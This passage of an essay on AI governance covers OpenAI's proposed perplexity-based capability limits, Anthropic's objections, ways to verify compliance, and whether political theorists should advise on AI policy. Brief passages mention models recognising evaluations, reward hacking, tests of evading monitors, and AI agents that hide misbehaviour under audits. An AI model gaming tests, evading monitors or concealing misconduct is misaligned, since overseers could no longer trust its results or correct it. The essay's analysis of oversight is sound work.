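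The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and he wonders what Amodei's "democratic control" would mean in practice. Theorists can supply part of an answer: people should grant AI power only for limited purposes and periods, those affected should be able to appeal, and the companies should not set the public's agenda. But nobody has yet designed an institution that could meet these requirements for a system that operates much faster than a parliament, and designing one would take more than political theory.

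## Which other disciplines are needed, and for which questions

OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence shows that a single decision can require many kinds of expertise. In a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that AI companies agree on limits that would rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable themselves. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman fear humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

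The proposal's suggested yardstick is perplexity, alongside other tests. The Greek news site InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Anyone deciding whether to support it would need answers to at least seven questions.

| Question about the limit | Discipline | A question the discipline cannot answer |
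|---|---|---|
| What does perplexity measure, and how could a company get round it? | Computer science | How much danger is too much? |
| Would rival companies and countries keep the agreement? | International relations | How much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of a rival? |
| May competitors lawfully agree to it? | Law | Should the law let them? |
| Who would bear the cost? | Economics | Is it fair that they bear it? |
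| How did similar limits fare? | History | Will this one go the same way? |
| How would an agency run it? | Public administration | Who should give the agency its orders? |
| Who may set the limit, and for whom? | Political theory | Would the limit make anyone safer? |

The answers depend on one another. Rivals have little reason to keep an agreement if nobody can check compliance, and checking compliance requires a good way to measure it.

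### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how well it does this, researchers run it on text that it hasn't seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each actual token)

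Here N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this average the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always split its probability equally between two tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score for every company's models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning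 that models write out.

Perplexity stays useful longer than most benchmarks, which models outgrow within a few years. Researchers have tracked it since before GPT-3. But nobody knows what a given score means until a model reaches it. Pachocki says that he doesn't know which abilities will appear next and that his company may not be testing for them. A limit of 0.70 would therefore set an exact score but give regulators only a vague idea of the danger it represents.

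Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. But he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

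| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure once it became a target. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models get lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This gives the third objection some support, since limiting pretraining might not make models safer.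 But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

Kaplan's figures are a decisive objection to a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had not proposed one, and Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. Kaplan's examples are also fairly old. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since. Perplexity may therefore track recent progress better than it did in the period Kaplan's examples come from.

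Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. The combined measures would probably give a more accurate picture than perplexity.

### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

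Specialists in international relations study whether states keep agreements when they could gain by cheating. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would carry on and overtake them. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies train on American models' outputs and adopt methods that American companies have already proved, so they would lose some of this help if American companies slowed down.

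ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. OpenAI's limit would presumably have a similar effect, since it would restrict what companies train and not just when they release it. The conclusion depends on an estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones, and Chinese engineers might discover more on their own if they had to.

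Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the lead people want depends more on how threatened they feel than on benchmarks. If so, better measurements of the lead will not settle whether to slow down, and might not reassure anyone, because people haven't decided how large a lead they would accept.

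American companies have reasons to distrust one another too. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards.

### How an agency would check

Perplexity would be hard for an inspector to use. OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code, while Anthropic uses different data and units. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights. An agency would need to test every company's model on the same text. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it was, and if it knew the text in advance, it could leave similar material out of pretraining and add it later. If the agency kept the text secret, a company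 that failed would have trouble challenging the result.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose checking how companies use their chips. Each company would log all its computing work, including who ran each job and on which model, and publish the share that went to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. They argue that simple logging would fail against companies determined to cheat, but extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent.

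Dean and Larsen's scheme requires someone to decide which research counts. Engineers who teach a model to notice its own mistakes may be making it safer, but they are probably also making it better at building other models. Dean and Larsen propose rules for making this decision, but inspectors would still have to apply them to many disputed cases.

Amodei favours legislation over voluntary limits. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants mandatory audits, a regulator that can ban a dangerous model's release, and independent assessors who have the same access as employees. Specialists in public administration would ask who pays the assessors and how to keep them independent of people they see every day. They could also say how many inspectors the agency needs and what it should do when two of them disagree.

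Economists can help set the penalties. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from the standard rule that misconduct is not worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If breaking the limit is worth $2 billion to a company and it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $20 billion. The paper itself is about AI agents. It finds that stricter audits lead the agents that still misbehave to hide it better, and that rare audits work only if the evidence survives. Companies may be harder to deter than agents in one respect, because a government can't collect more than a company has, while a developer can set any penalty in an agent's training.

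### Costs, law and precedent

A limit would first affect the companies closest to it. A company a year behind could keep training until it reached the limit, so it might welcome an agreement that the leaders found expensive. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue in a slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese companies. Other people would lose too, such as patients waiting for a drug that a better model would have helped to find. Economists can estimate these losses and compare them with the harm that a delay might prevent, but adding them up does not show who ought to bear them.

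Lawyers would ask whether the companies may legally agree to a shared cap at all. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a promise not to build a better model looks rather like one. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in AI companies, through measures such as independent auditors. His remark is weak evidence that a shared cap would be lawful, because it was about those measures and he heads one of the companies. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as companies individually adopting common limits. That wording could matter, because courts treat separate decisions more leniently than a joint promise.

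If the government imposed the limit instead, the main legal issue would be how much discretion officials have. Just Security raises the same concern about Trump's order on frontier models.

OpenAI had made an earlier proposal. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that countries or companies might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. More than three years later, neither the cap nor the inspectorate exists. OpenAI's 2026 proposal instead limits how capable AI becomes relative to people, and it doesn't include an inspectorate.

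Older cases are more informative because they show what happened when governments acted. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships but not their cruisers, and then competed in building cruisers. Kaplan predicts something similar if companies limit pretraining but not reinforcement learning. The treaty did restrain battleship building for over a decade, until Japan withdrew. One case can't show how likely a similar outcome is with AI, and inspectors can count battleships more easily than they can measure a model.

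### Asking technologists an economic question

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, gives an example of what can happen when a government leaves out a discipline. In 2020 the Trump administration and Congress set up a task force to study the creation of the National AI Research Resource, whose users would include students and researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts in AI or related fields. According to Mittelsteadt, their final report explained in detail how to administer the resource and implement its services, but devoted only two paragraphs of its 104 pages to the problem the resource was supposed to solve.

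Part of that problem was economic. Supporters of the resource worried that the cost of computing kept people outside the big technology companies from innovating in AI. Mittelsteadt says market research finds that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier to entry. He infers that the task force assumed the opposite because its members were not equipped to check, and so recommended a solution to a problem that may not exist.

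The evidence supports only part of this. Two paragraphs seem too few for the premise of an expensive programme, and the members' training is a plausible explanation. But Congress had asked the task force to study how to create a resource, and economists with the same instructions might also have written mostly about that. The Biden administration added an economist and a nontechnical policy expert in auxiliary roles, and Mittelsteadt still found the report lopsided. Perhaps those two had too little authority, or the members' training was not the main cause.

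His point about barriers to entry also leaves out university students. A start-up can raise money from investors to rent computing power, but a student usually can't, so the resource might be useful even if the market works well for companies. Mittelsteadt doesn't say that the resource was a bad idea or that the task force failed. His example is decent evidence that a panel of technologists can leave an economic premise unexamined, but weak evidence that an economist would have changed the recommendation. It also supports consulting economists about economics, so anyone who wants political theorists on a panel still has to identify a question that needs them.

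A panel of computer scientists could make the same mistake with OpenAI's limit. It could spend a year working out how to compare perplexity between companies and never ask whether companies should be setting the limit.

### Combining preferences about a limit

Some questions need two disciplines. Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, includes Condorcet's voting cycle and Arrow's theorem. It connects political theory to system design by turning a principle into a mathematical condition, or axiom, that engineers can check. For example, the principle that everyone's opinion should count equally becomes the condition that the result stays the same if any two people swap ballots.

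In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory to the whole process of building AI. They identify choices that the public could help make at each stage, including whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, how to label it and what goals to train for. They match these choices to problems that social choice theorists already study, such as electing several winners at once, dividing up a budget or pooling people's judgements about a fact. They also treat the finished AI system as a voting rule, since it takes in people's preferences and produces a decision, and ask which axioms it satisfies.

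Suppose five companies were to vote on the lowest log-perplexity that a model may reach. Their preferred limits are 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.65, and each company prefers limits closer to its own. The median, 0.74, beats any other limit by at least three votes to two, so the cycle in the example of Ann, Ben and Cal cannot arise. Using the median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the company that wants 0.65 claimed to want 0.40, the median would stay at 0.74, whereas the average would fall from 0.726 to 0.676.

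This works because the companies are choosing a point on a single scale. If they followed Kaplan's advice and voted on several measures together, such as benchmark scores, success at evading monitors and the length of a delay, no package might beat all the others, and whoever set the order of the votes could again influence the result. Perplexity is therefore convenient to vote on, even though it is a poor measure of danger. A designer could instead let people vote on each measure separately, but then voters couldn't express trade-offs, such as accepting a more capable model only if the delay were longer.

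The choice of voters also matters. If four delegates chosen by the public joined the five companies and all wanted 0.78, the median would move from 0.74 to 0.78. The mathematics is sound with either five voters or nine, and it can't show which group has the right to decide. Lazar and Pascal would object to a vote by the five companies alone because companies cannot authorise themselves. A political theorist would also ask about people in other countries, who would live with the result without having chosen any of the delegates.

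Bachmann and colleagues accept that their methods cannot replace identifying everyone affected and giving marginalised people a real say. They think different groups' votes may deserve different weights at different stages, and that people should set the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. Somebody would then have to choose the council's members and the experts who advise it.

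## Arguments for and against giving political theorists a special advisory role

Whoever picks the experts for such a council will have to decide whether to keep a place for a political theorist. The case for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about advanced AI involve normative questions.
2. Political theorists have a skill that helps people answer such questions.
3. Decisions are better when people with that skill advise on them.
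4. A government can use their advice without becoming less democratic.
5. So governments should give political theorists a special role in advising on advanced AI.

The conclusion could mean only that officials should hear from political theorists before they decide, or it could mean that theorists should have reserved seats or votes on advisory bodies. The premises support the first claim fairly well and the second much less, partly because theorists disagree with one another.

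### Value judgements in technical jobs

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the GPT-5.6 delay alone raised the questions of who may hold back a model and how much risk the public should bear. But politicians may not need expert advice on such questions. Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, describes a "standard view" on which experts supply the facts and politicians supply the values. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists could estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus and how much it would harm children's mental health, but politicians had to weigh one against the other. On this view, there is no work for political theorists, because politicians make the value judgments.

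In AI policy the two parts are hard to separate. Trump's executive order, for example, leaves an intelligence official to weigh danger against benefit when setting the hacking threshold for covered frontier models. A political theorist who read a draft of the order could have pointed this out and suggested that elected politicians decide how much danger to tolerate. Supporters of the standard view should welcome that advice, since it would return a value judgement to politicians.

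### Volacu's three reasons

Alexandru Volacu, who directs the Bucharest Center for Political Theory, argues in Justice Everywhere's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Political Philosophers* that political philosophers should speak up about AI. He gives three reasons why they may have a weightier duty than some other academics to engage with it in public. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there, since they stay with the familiar topics that journals and hiring committees reward.

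His first reason is that political philosophy is about designing institutions, whether philosophers propose particular rules or clarify the values behind them. This is true, but specialists in public administration design institutions too, and they know more about how agencies work. A theorist is more likely to be useful for deciding what an institution is for and whom it should answer to.

Volacu also believes that political philosophers are especially good at spotting objectionable practices and arrangements, though his only evidence is his own impression of the field. He admits that they often hold back from the all-things-considered judgements that institutional design requires. If both claims are true, a theorist may do more good by criticising somebody else's draft than by writing one. Lazar and Pascal offered this kind of criticism when they noted that companies that invite the public's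 views still choose the questions.

His remaining reason is independence. Many political philosophers have secure, publicly funded jobs, so they can counterbalance officials and companies with an interest in the outcome. This is true of a tenured professor with no outside income, but not of a theorist employed by a developer, such as Gabriel. Even the professor may stop being independent once she hopes for another government appointment.

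Volacu points out that AI scientists have asked for help. He quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind ChatGPT, who wrote in 2023 that the solutions involve "social and human considerations" as well as technical ones. Bengio's appeal carries some weight because he was drawing attention to fields other than his own. But he asked for researchers in the social sciences and humanities generally, so a government could meet his request by appointing an economist and a historian, without a political theorist.

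Volacu wants philosophers to work on the risk that AI will destroy humanity, as well as on nearer problems such as biased policing software and mass unemployment. He criticises Risse for leaving the risk of extinction aside as too large and speculative to assess. Political theorists have no special ability to estimate that risk, but it is much closer to their usual work to ask whether a company may impose a 1 percent chance of extinction on everyone in the hope of curing cancer.

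These are reasons for theorists to speak and for officials to listen to them. Volacu suggests newspaper articles, podcasts, popular books and contributions to regulation, but he doesn't ask for reserved seats for theorists. He also thinks the duty may fall on the profession as a whole, which would leave most of its members free to work on something else.

### What moral experts might know

The second premise, that theorists have a relevant skill, has divided philosophers for half a century. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people with training in moral argument, and time to use it, are more likely than others to reach sound conclusions. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Singer expects a moral expert to gather information, assess its relevance, combine it with a basic moral position and eliminate bias. A good judge does much the same. Elster adds that practical experience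 can produce moral expertise, so doctors probably know more about medical ethics than laypeople do.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several popular reasons for doubting that philosophers have moral expertise, including their extreme disagreement and the lack of a clear way to identify an expert. His own reason is that moral philosophers treat even a developed theory as resting on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects this argument. A comparison with grammar suggests one weakness in it. A linguist can state rules that English speakers follow without knowing them, but she can't tell them that a sentence they all find natural is wrong. Moral philosophers could likewise be experts on what people's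 moral beliefs imply without being experts on which beliefs to hold. Archard allows for something like this, since he accepts that philosophers may be the only people who can fully develop a set of moral judgements.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly thinks that philosophers are no better equipped than anyone else to say what is morally right, but that they can be experts on the structure of moral arguments and on how general moral claims apply to particular situations.

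Lamb (2018), in *Political philosophy and the nature of expertise*, is more sceptical. He sees an essential overlap between what political philosophers do and what citizens do when they argue about politics. He regards scholarly expertise as a status that institutions confer regardless of knowledge, and thinks it gives nobody authority over how a community should live. This is a good objection to letting professors make the rules, but a weaker one to asking for their advice, because an argument can be worth hearing even if its author's academic title adds nothing to it.

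Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, describes the skill more exactly using a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Strong moral experts know the correct moral position and reason soundly from it. Weak moral experts know several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo claims only that moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. His article is about how individuals form moral beliefs, not how governments make policy, but the distinction between strong and weak experts is useful for both.

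A political theorist can help a policymaker without knowing which view is correct. Suppose a minister wants to nationalise Halden, the company whose founder can switch off the AI system that runs a small country's hospitals, banks and schools. The minister says nobody should have that much power over the country. A theorist can show him that this is an equally strong reason not to give the switch to the president. He may then decide to limit the president's power too, or realise that he was really worried about foreign ownership.

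Elster warns that this kind of help is less neutral than it looks. A set of values rarely settles a policy, because somebody has to interpret vague words and weigh the values against each other. Norway's biotechnology act, for example, tells officials to respect human dignity, human rights and personal integrity. Whoever applies it to stem-cell research has to decide what dignity requires, and may change their mind about the general principle after seeing where it leads. An adviser who claims only to be working out what the minister's values imply could therefore be adding her own. She can reduce this risk by telling him where her reasoning depends on a judgement he might not share.

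Philosophers' own opinions about moral expertise do little to settle whether political theorists should have a special advisory role. In *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), Yarden Niv and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, about a third of whom had served as expert advisers at least once. They found that philosophers were more sceptical of moral expertise in societies with stronger support for liberal-democratic values. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that some philosophers conclude that there are no moral experts because they think such experts would threaten democracy. That would be a mistake in reasoning, but other differences between countries could explain the pattern.

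Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan published an article on the same data in 2022, and other scholars have cited it as evidence that philosophers have superior analytical abilities in moral matters. But the survey asked philosophers what they believed and did not test their abilities. The philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not think they knew better than others what is right or wrong, though they broadly agreed that their background gave them something to contribute.

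### Tests of philosophers' judgement

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

In one scenario, a disease threatened to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a safe programme that would save 200 of them and a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under the safe programme. Under either wording, both options save 200 people on average (¼ × 800 for the gamble). The results below combine this scenario with a similar one about a nuclear meltdown.

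| Participants | Chose the gamble when the options described deaths | Chose the gamble when the options described people saved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Others | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The wording of the cases swayed philosophers at least as much as everyone else, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew about such effects, or who claimed expertise on them, were no less affected.

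The order of the questions also affected participants' answers. They judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life: diverting it onto a track where it would hit someone, and putting someone in its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent of those who read about the diversion first rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 56 percent of those who read about it second. This group had only 99 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

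Results for general principles were mixed. The order of the cases did not significantly affect whether philosophers thought it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. But in another comparison, 32 percent of those who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor said it was morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way than in an impersonal one, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about pushing him.

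The wording effect may be partly reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected responses to the second scenario each person read just as much, but it affected them less.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann describe another, later test in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). In one of their cases, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants judged whether Carl should make noises that will result in the swimmers being saved, and others whether he should make noises that will result in the fisherman being killed. The wording again influenced moral philosophers, although the study has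 been cited as showing a slight advantage for them.

This weakens the case for giving a political theorist's verdict extra weight. It does less to weaken the claim that theorists can analyse arguments, because participants were giving quick verdicts on puzzles, while members of a panel have months to think and colleagues who can object. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Mintz-Woo cites newer work finding that people who study philosophy tend to reason better. Good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy, but a government looking for advisers doesn't need to know whether the skill came before the training.

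The people who would otherwise make these judgements have biases too. In another study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, intelligence analysts were more susceptible to wording of this kind than college students, and under Trump's order an intelligence official sets the threshold. Any panel on AI should probably receive its questions in more than one wording. For example, the panel should see both that delaying a model will protect 200 of 800 vulnerable hospitals and that 600 will remain exposed.

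### Advice that a minister cannot follow

The third premise, that such advice improves decisions, is the hardest to test. Elster points out that nobody can check the track record of moral advice as they could a weather forecaster's, because no event will show that the advice was correct. He adds that technical experts don't always have a clear record either. For example, unemployment may fall after a government adopts an economist's policy, but for some other reason. Still, economists have more of a record than theorists, who have almost none. The evidence that theorists improve decisions is mostly indirect, such as reports from advisory committees that their philosopher members helped colleagues state a dilemma more precisely.

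Advice can also fail because the person receiving it can't follow the argument. Elster distinguishes taking advice, in which a politician weighs the expert's reasons, from deference, in which he accepts the conclusion because an expert reached it. Singer has defended ethics commissions by arguing that politicians remain free to reject their advice. Elster replies that rejecting it can be risky. If a minister can't assess an expert's argument but thinks she is more likely than he is to be right, he must either defer to her or knowingly take a greater risk of making the wrong decision. If he defers, the expert has more influence over a political question than other citizens do.

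According to Elster, this dilemma should not arise, because governments owe citizens justifications that they can understand. If an argument is too complicated for the minister, it is probably too complicated for the public, and the minister shouldn't base a policy on it, even if it is correct. Elster accepts that governments will lose some good advice this way. An evaluation of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on medical and biological research, found that some of the council's intended readers did think its reports too difficult.

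Elster's rule applies to the normative parts of an argument. A minister can rely on mathematicians for the proof of Arrow's theorem, as he relies on engineers to judge the strength of a bridge. But if a theorist tells him to give up one of Arrow's conditions for a fair vote, he needs to understand what he would be giving up and be able to explain it to voters.

### Depoliticization

The remaining premise is about democracy. Cathrine Holst, a scholar at the University of Oslo, starts from ten worries about the quality of expert advice and ten about its effect on democracy. She then asks which of them change when the experts are moral or political philosophers, a group in which she includes political scientists who specialise in political theory. These are some of her main comparisons:

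| Worry about experts | What changes when they are philosophers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They take over questions that belong to politics | Governments may hand them openly ethical questions as well as technical ones | Grows |
| Unelected people gain too much power | New ethics bodies add to the existing expert bodies | May grow |
| Citizens no longer see the laws as their own | Citizens may also stop feeling responsible for the moral judgements behind the laws | May grow |
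| Experts hide values in technical advice | Philosophers usually state their values and argue for them | Shrinks |
| They have a financial interest in the outcome | Philosophers mostly have fewer ties to companies than economists or medical scientists do | Shrinks, though more advisory work could reverse this |
| They see only what their discipline sees | Philosophers may neglect context, evidence and what is feasible | Takes a different form |
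| Outsiders can't tell good experts from bad | Everyday examples are easy to check, but the theories behind them may not be | Takes a different form |

One worry about giving political theorists a special advisory role is depoliticization, which means handing a contested political choice to experts as though it had a settled technical or ethical answer. Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide which disabled people receive benefits. It appoints an ethics council of five philosophers, who conclude after six months that the plan is ethically acceptable. The minister tells parliament that the experts have settled the ethics and that members should debate only the budget. A member who thinks only a human should make such decisions now appears to be disputing an expert finding, although she has as much right to a view as the philosophers do.

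One can make this objection and still believe that some moral opinions are better than others. Holst accepts that some answers to normative questions are more reasonable than others and that expert advice can help. But she argues that citizens reasonably disagree about many of these questions and that, in a democracy, they should decide which values guide policy. Archard also appeals to autonomy and democracy when he says that philosophers should not want others to defer to them.

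Technical experts can depoliticize a question just as thoroughly. If engineers set the limit on AI at a log-perplexity of 0.70, most people would not notice that anyone had made a value judgement. Holst thinks philosophers have the advantage of working in the open, where citizens can see the value judgement and object to it. She adds that philosophers who study democracy can warn the public about giving experts too much power. But how openly philosophers work depends on what their panel publishes. If the ethics council in the example published only the words "ethically acceptable", it would hide its reasoning as effectively as a number would.

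### Holst's safeguards

Holst treats these worries as problems of institutional design and proposes three kinds of safeguard. One is a set of rules requiring experts to use sound research, answer the question the government gave them and discuss value judgements openly. Governments should be able to exclude advisers who do sloppy work or have a stake in the result. For a panel on AI, that would mean reading a philosopher's publications and checking whether she has taken money from a developer.

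Outsiders should also review the theorists' advice. Other philosophers, including some who start from different assumptions, should examine the arguments, and specialists should check the facts. Civil servants can assess whether a proposal would work, and the people it affects, parliament and the wider public can challenge its values. Advisers should also explain the limits of their competence. For example, a theorist who recommends a new AI regulator should say that she does not know how many inspectors it would need.

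The third kind concerns who sits on a body and who controls it. Governments should not be able to steer the advice, and members should differ enough in training and outlook to catch one another's mistakes. Holst therefore supports adding philosophers to panels that other professions dominate, but warns against panels made up only or mainly of philosophers, and against asking a single "wise man", such as a philosophy professor, to assess a new technology. All-philosopher panels would make depoliticization worse and lack people able to correct mistakes about the technology. The benefits council might have reached a different conclusion if one of its members had known how often such systems wrongly reject claims.

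Several of these measures would also make expert bodies more democratic. Holst suggests publishing committees' background papers, consulting lay people and placing ethics bodies in parliament. She recognises that openness may make members speak less freely and can let lobbyists work out whom to press. Her proposals are fairly abstract, as she acknowledges, and she doesn't test them against the records of particular committees.

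### A panel that disagrees

Suppose the government of Halden's country asks three political theorists who should control the company's AI system. All three are well qualified and have read the same literature.

- Lind would leave the system with the founder, who has never misused it. She thinks that what matters is the chance of interference, and that the state would interfere more often.
- Adler is a republican. She doesn't much mind who owns the system as long as a court can block any change to it.
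- Osei thinks that nobody may run so much of a country's life without the people's permission. He wants a referendum, followed by public ownership if voters approve.

This disagreement doesn't refute the second premise, because all three may have valid arguments. But the government can't adopt all three recommendations, and it has no track record to help it choose between them. If it asks the panel to vote, each option gets one vote. A minister who wants public ownership could then replace Lind with someone who agrees with Osei, and the panel would recommend public ownership by two votes to one. This would look like an expert finding, although the minister had decided the result by choosing the members.

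The panel could do better by reporting where its members disagree and why. Lind would change her mind if the chance of interference in a given year were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10,000, so part of her disagreement with the others is factual, and investigators could look into it. Adler would want the court whatever the figure was. All three could support advance notice of changes and a quick way to switch suppliers, since these measures would reduce the risk, weaken the founder's hold over the country and make it easier for voters to change their minds later. The panel could recommend them unanimously and leave the question of ownership to parliament. A minister would also find it difficult to use such a report to depoliticize the question by claiming that experts had settled it, because the report would give three different answers.

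Most panels will have at most one political theorist, who must decide whether to argue for her own view or describe the range of views. Mintz-Woo discusses the philosopher Hegstad's proposal that philosophers on a commission should each defend their own position if the commission includes a variety of moral views. Mintz-Woo thinks a lone philosopher should instead lay out several positions and show where they converge. This seems right for a panel on AI. If Adler were the only theorist among twenty engineers and economists and argued only for her court, the others might think that political theory had a single answer. A government with one place to fill should therefore look for someone who can fairly describe arguments she rejects.

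Scientists also disagree, and nobody concludes that governments should stop consulting them. But enough evidence eventually settles some of their disputes, whereas Lind, Adler and Osei could agree on every fact about Halden and still disagree about who should control it.

### A hearing, a seat or a vote

The weak conclusion, that theorists are worth hearing before a decision as large as whether to cap the capability of AI, requires only that they sometimes notice a hidden value judgement or an implication that officials have missed. It would cost little to commission a paper or invite two theorists with opposing views to give evidence, and officials could ignore any advice that wasn't useful. The evidence on philosophers' biases doesn't undermine this conclusion, because officials could judge the arguments for themselves, although they might not listen.

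The case for reserved seats needs further premises. One is that governments would otherwise leave theorists out. Congress did something like this when it required the members of the National AI Research Resource task force to be technical experts in AI or related subjects. But philosophers can be appointed to committees without a reserved seat. British law reserved a place for a lawyer on the committee that advised on animal experiments. It reserved none for philosophers, but the committee usually included one.

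A second premise is that only political theorists could do the job. The philosopher Kai Nielsen denied that philosophers have any special technique for moral and social problems that a lawyer, a historian or a novelist lacks. He probably went too far, since few novelists know the arguments about domination or consent. Some constitutional lawyers do know them, however. Reserving a seat for a political theorist would also start disputes about who counts as one. It would be better to require a panel to include someone who can set out the competing arguments about who should have power over AI and on what terms. A political theorist would be an obvious candidate, but a legal scholar with the right background could also apply.

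Special voting rights are the hardest to justify. They would make sense if theorists were better than other people at reaching the right verdict, but the experiments give no reason to think they are. On a body whose decisions bind others, such votes would also give a few unelected people more power than their fellow citizens over the questions on which citizens have the strongest claim to an equal say. A theorist on an advisory panel can vote on its report if all the members do, but she has no better claim than the panel's engineers to say how much risk the public should bear.

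## Consulting citizens as well as experts

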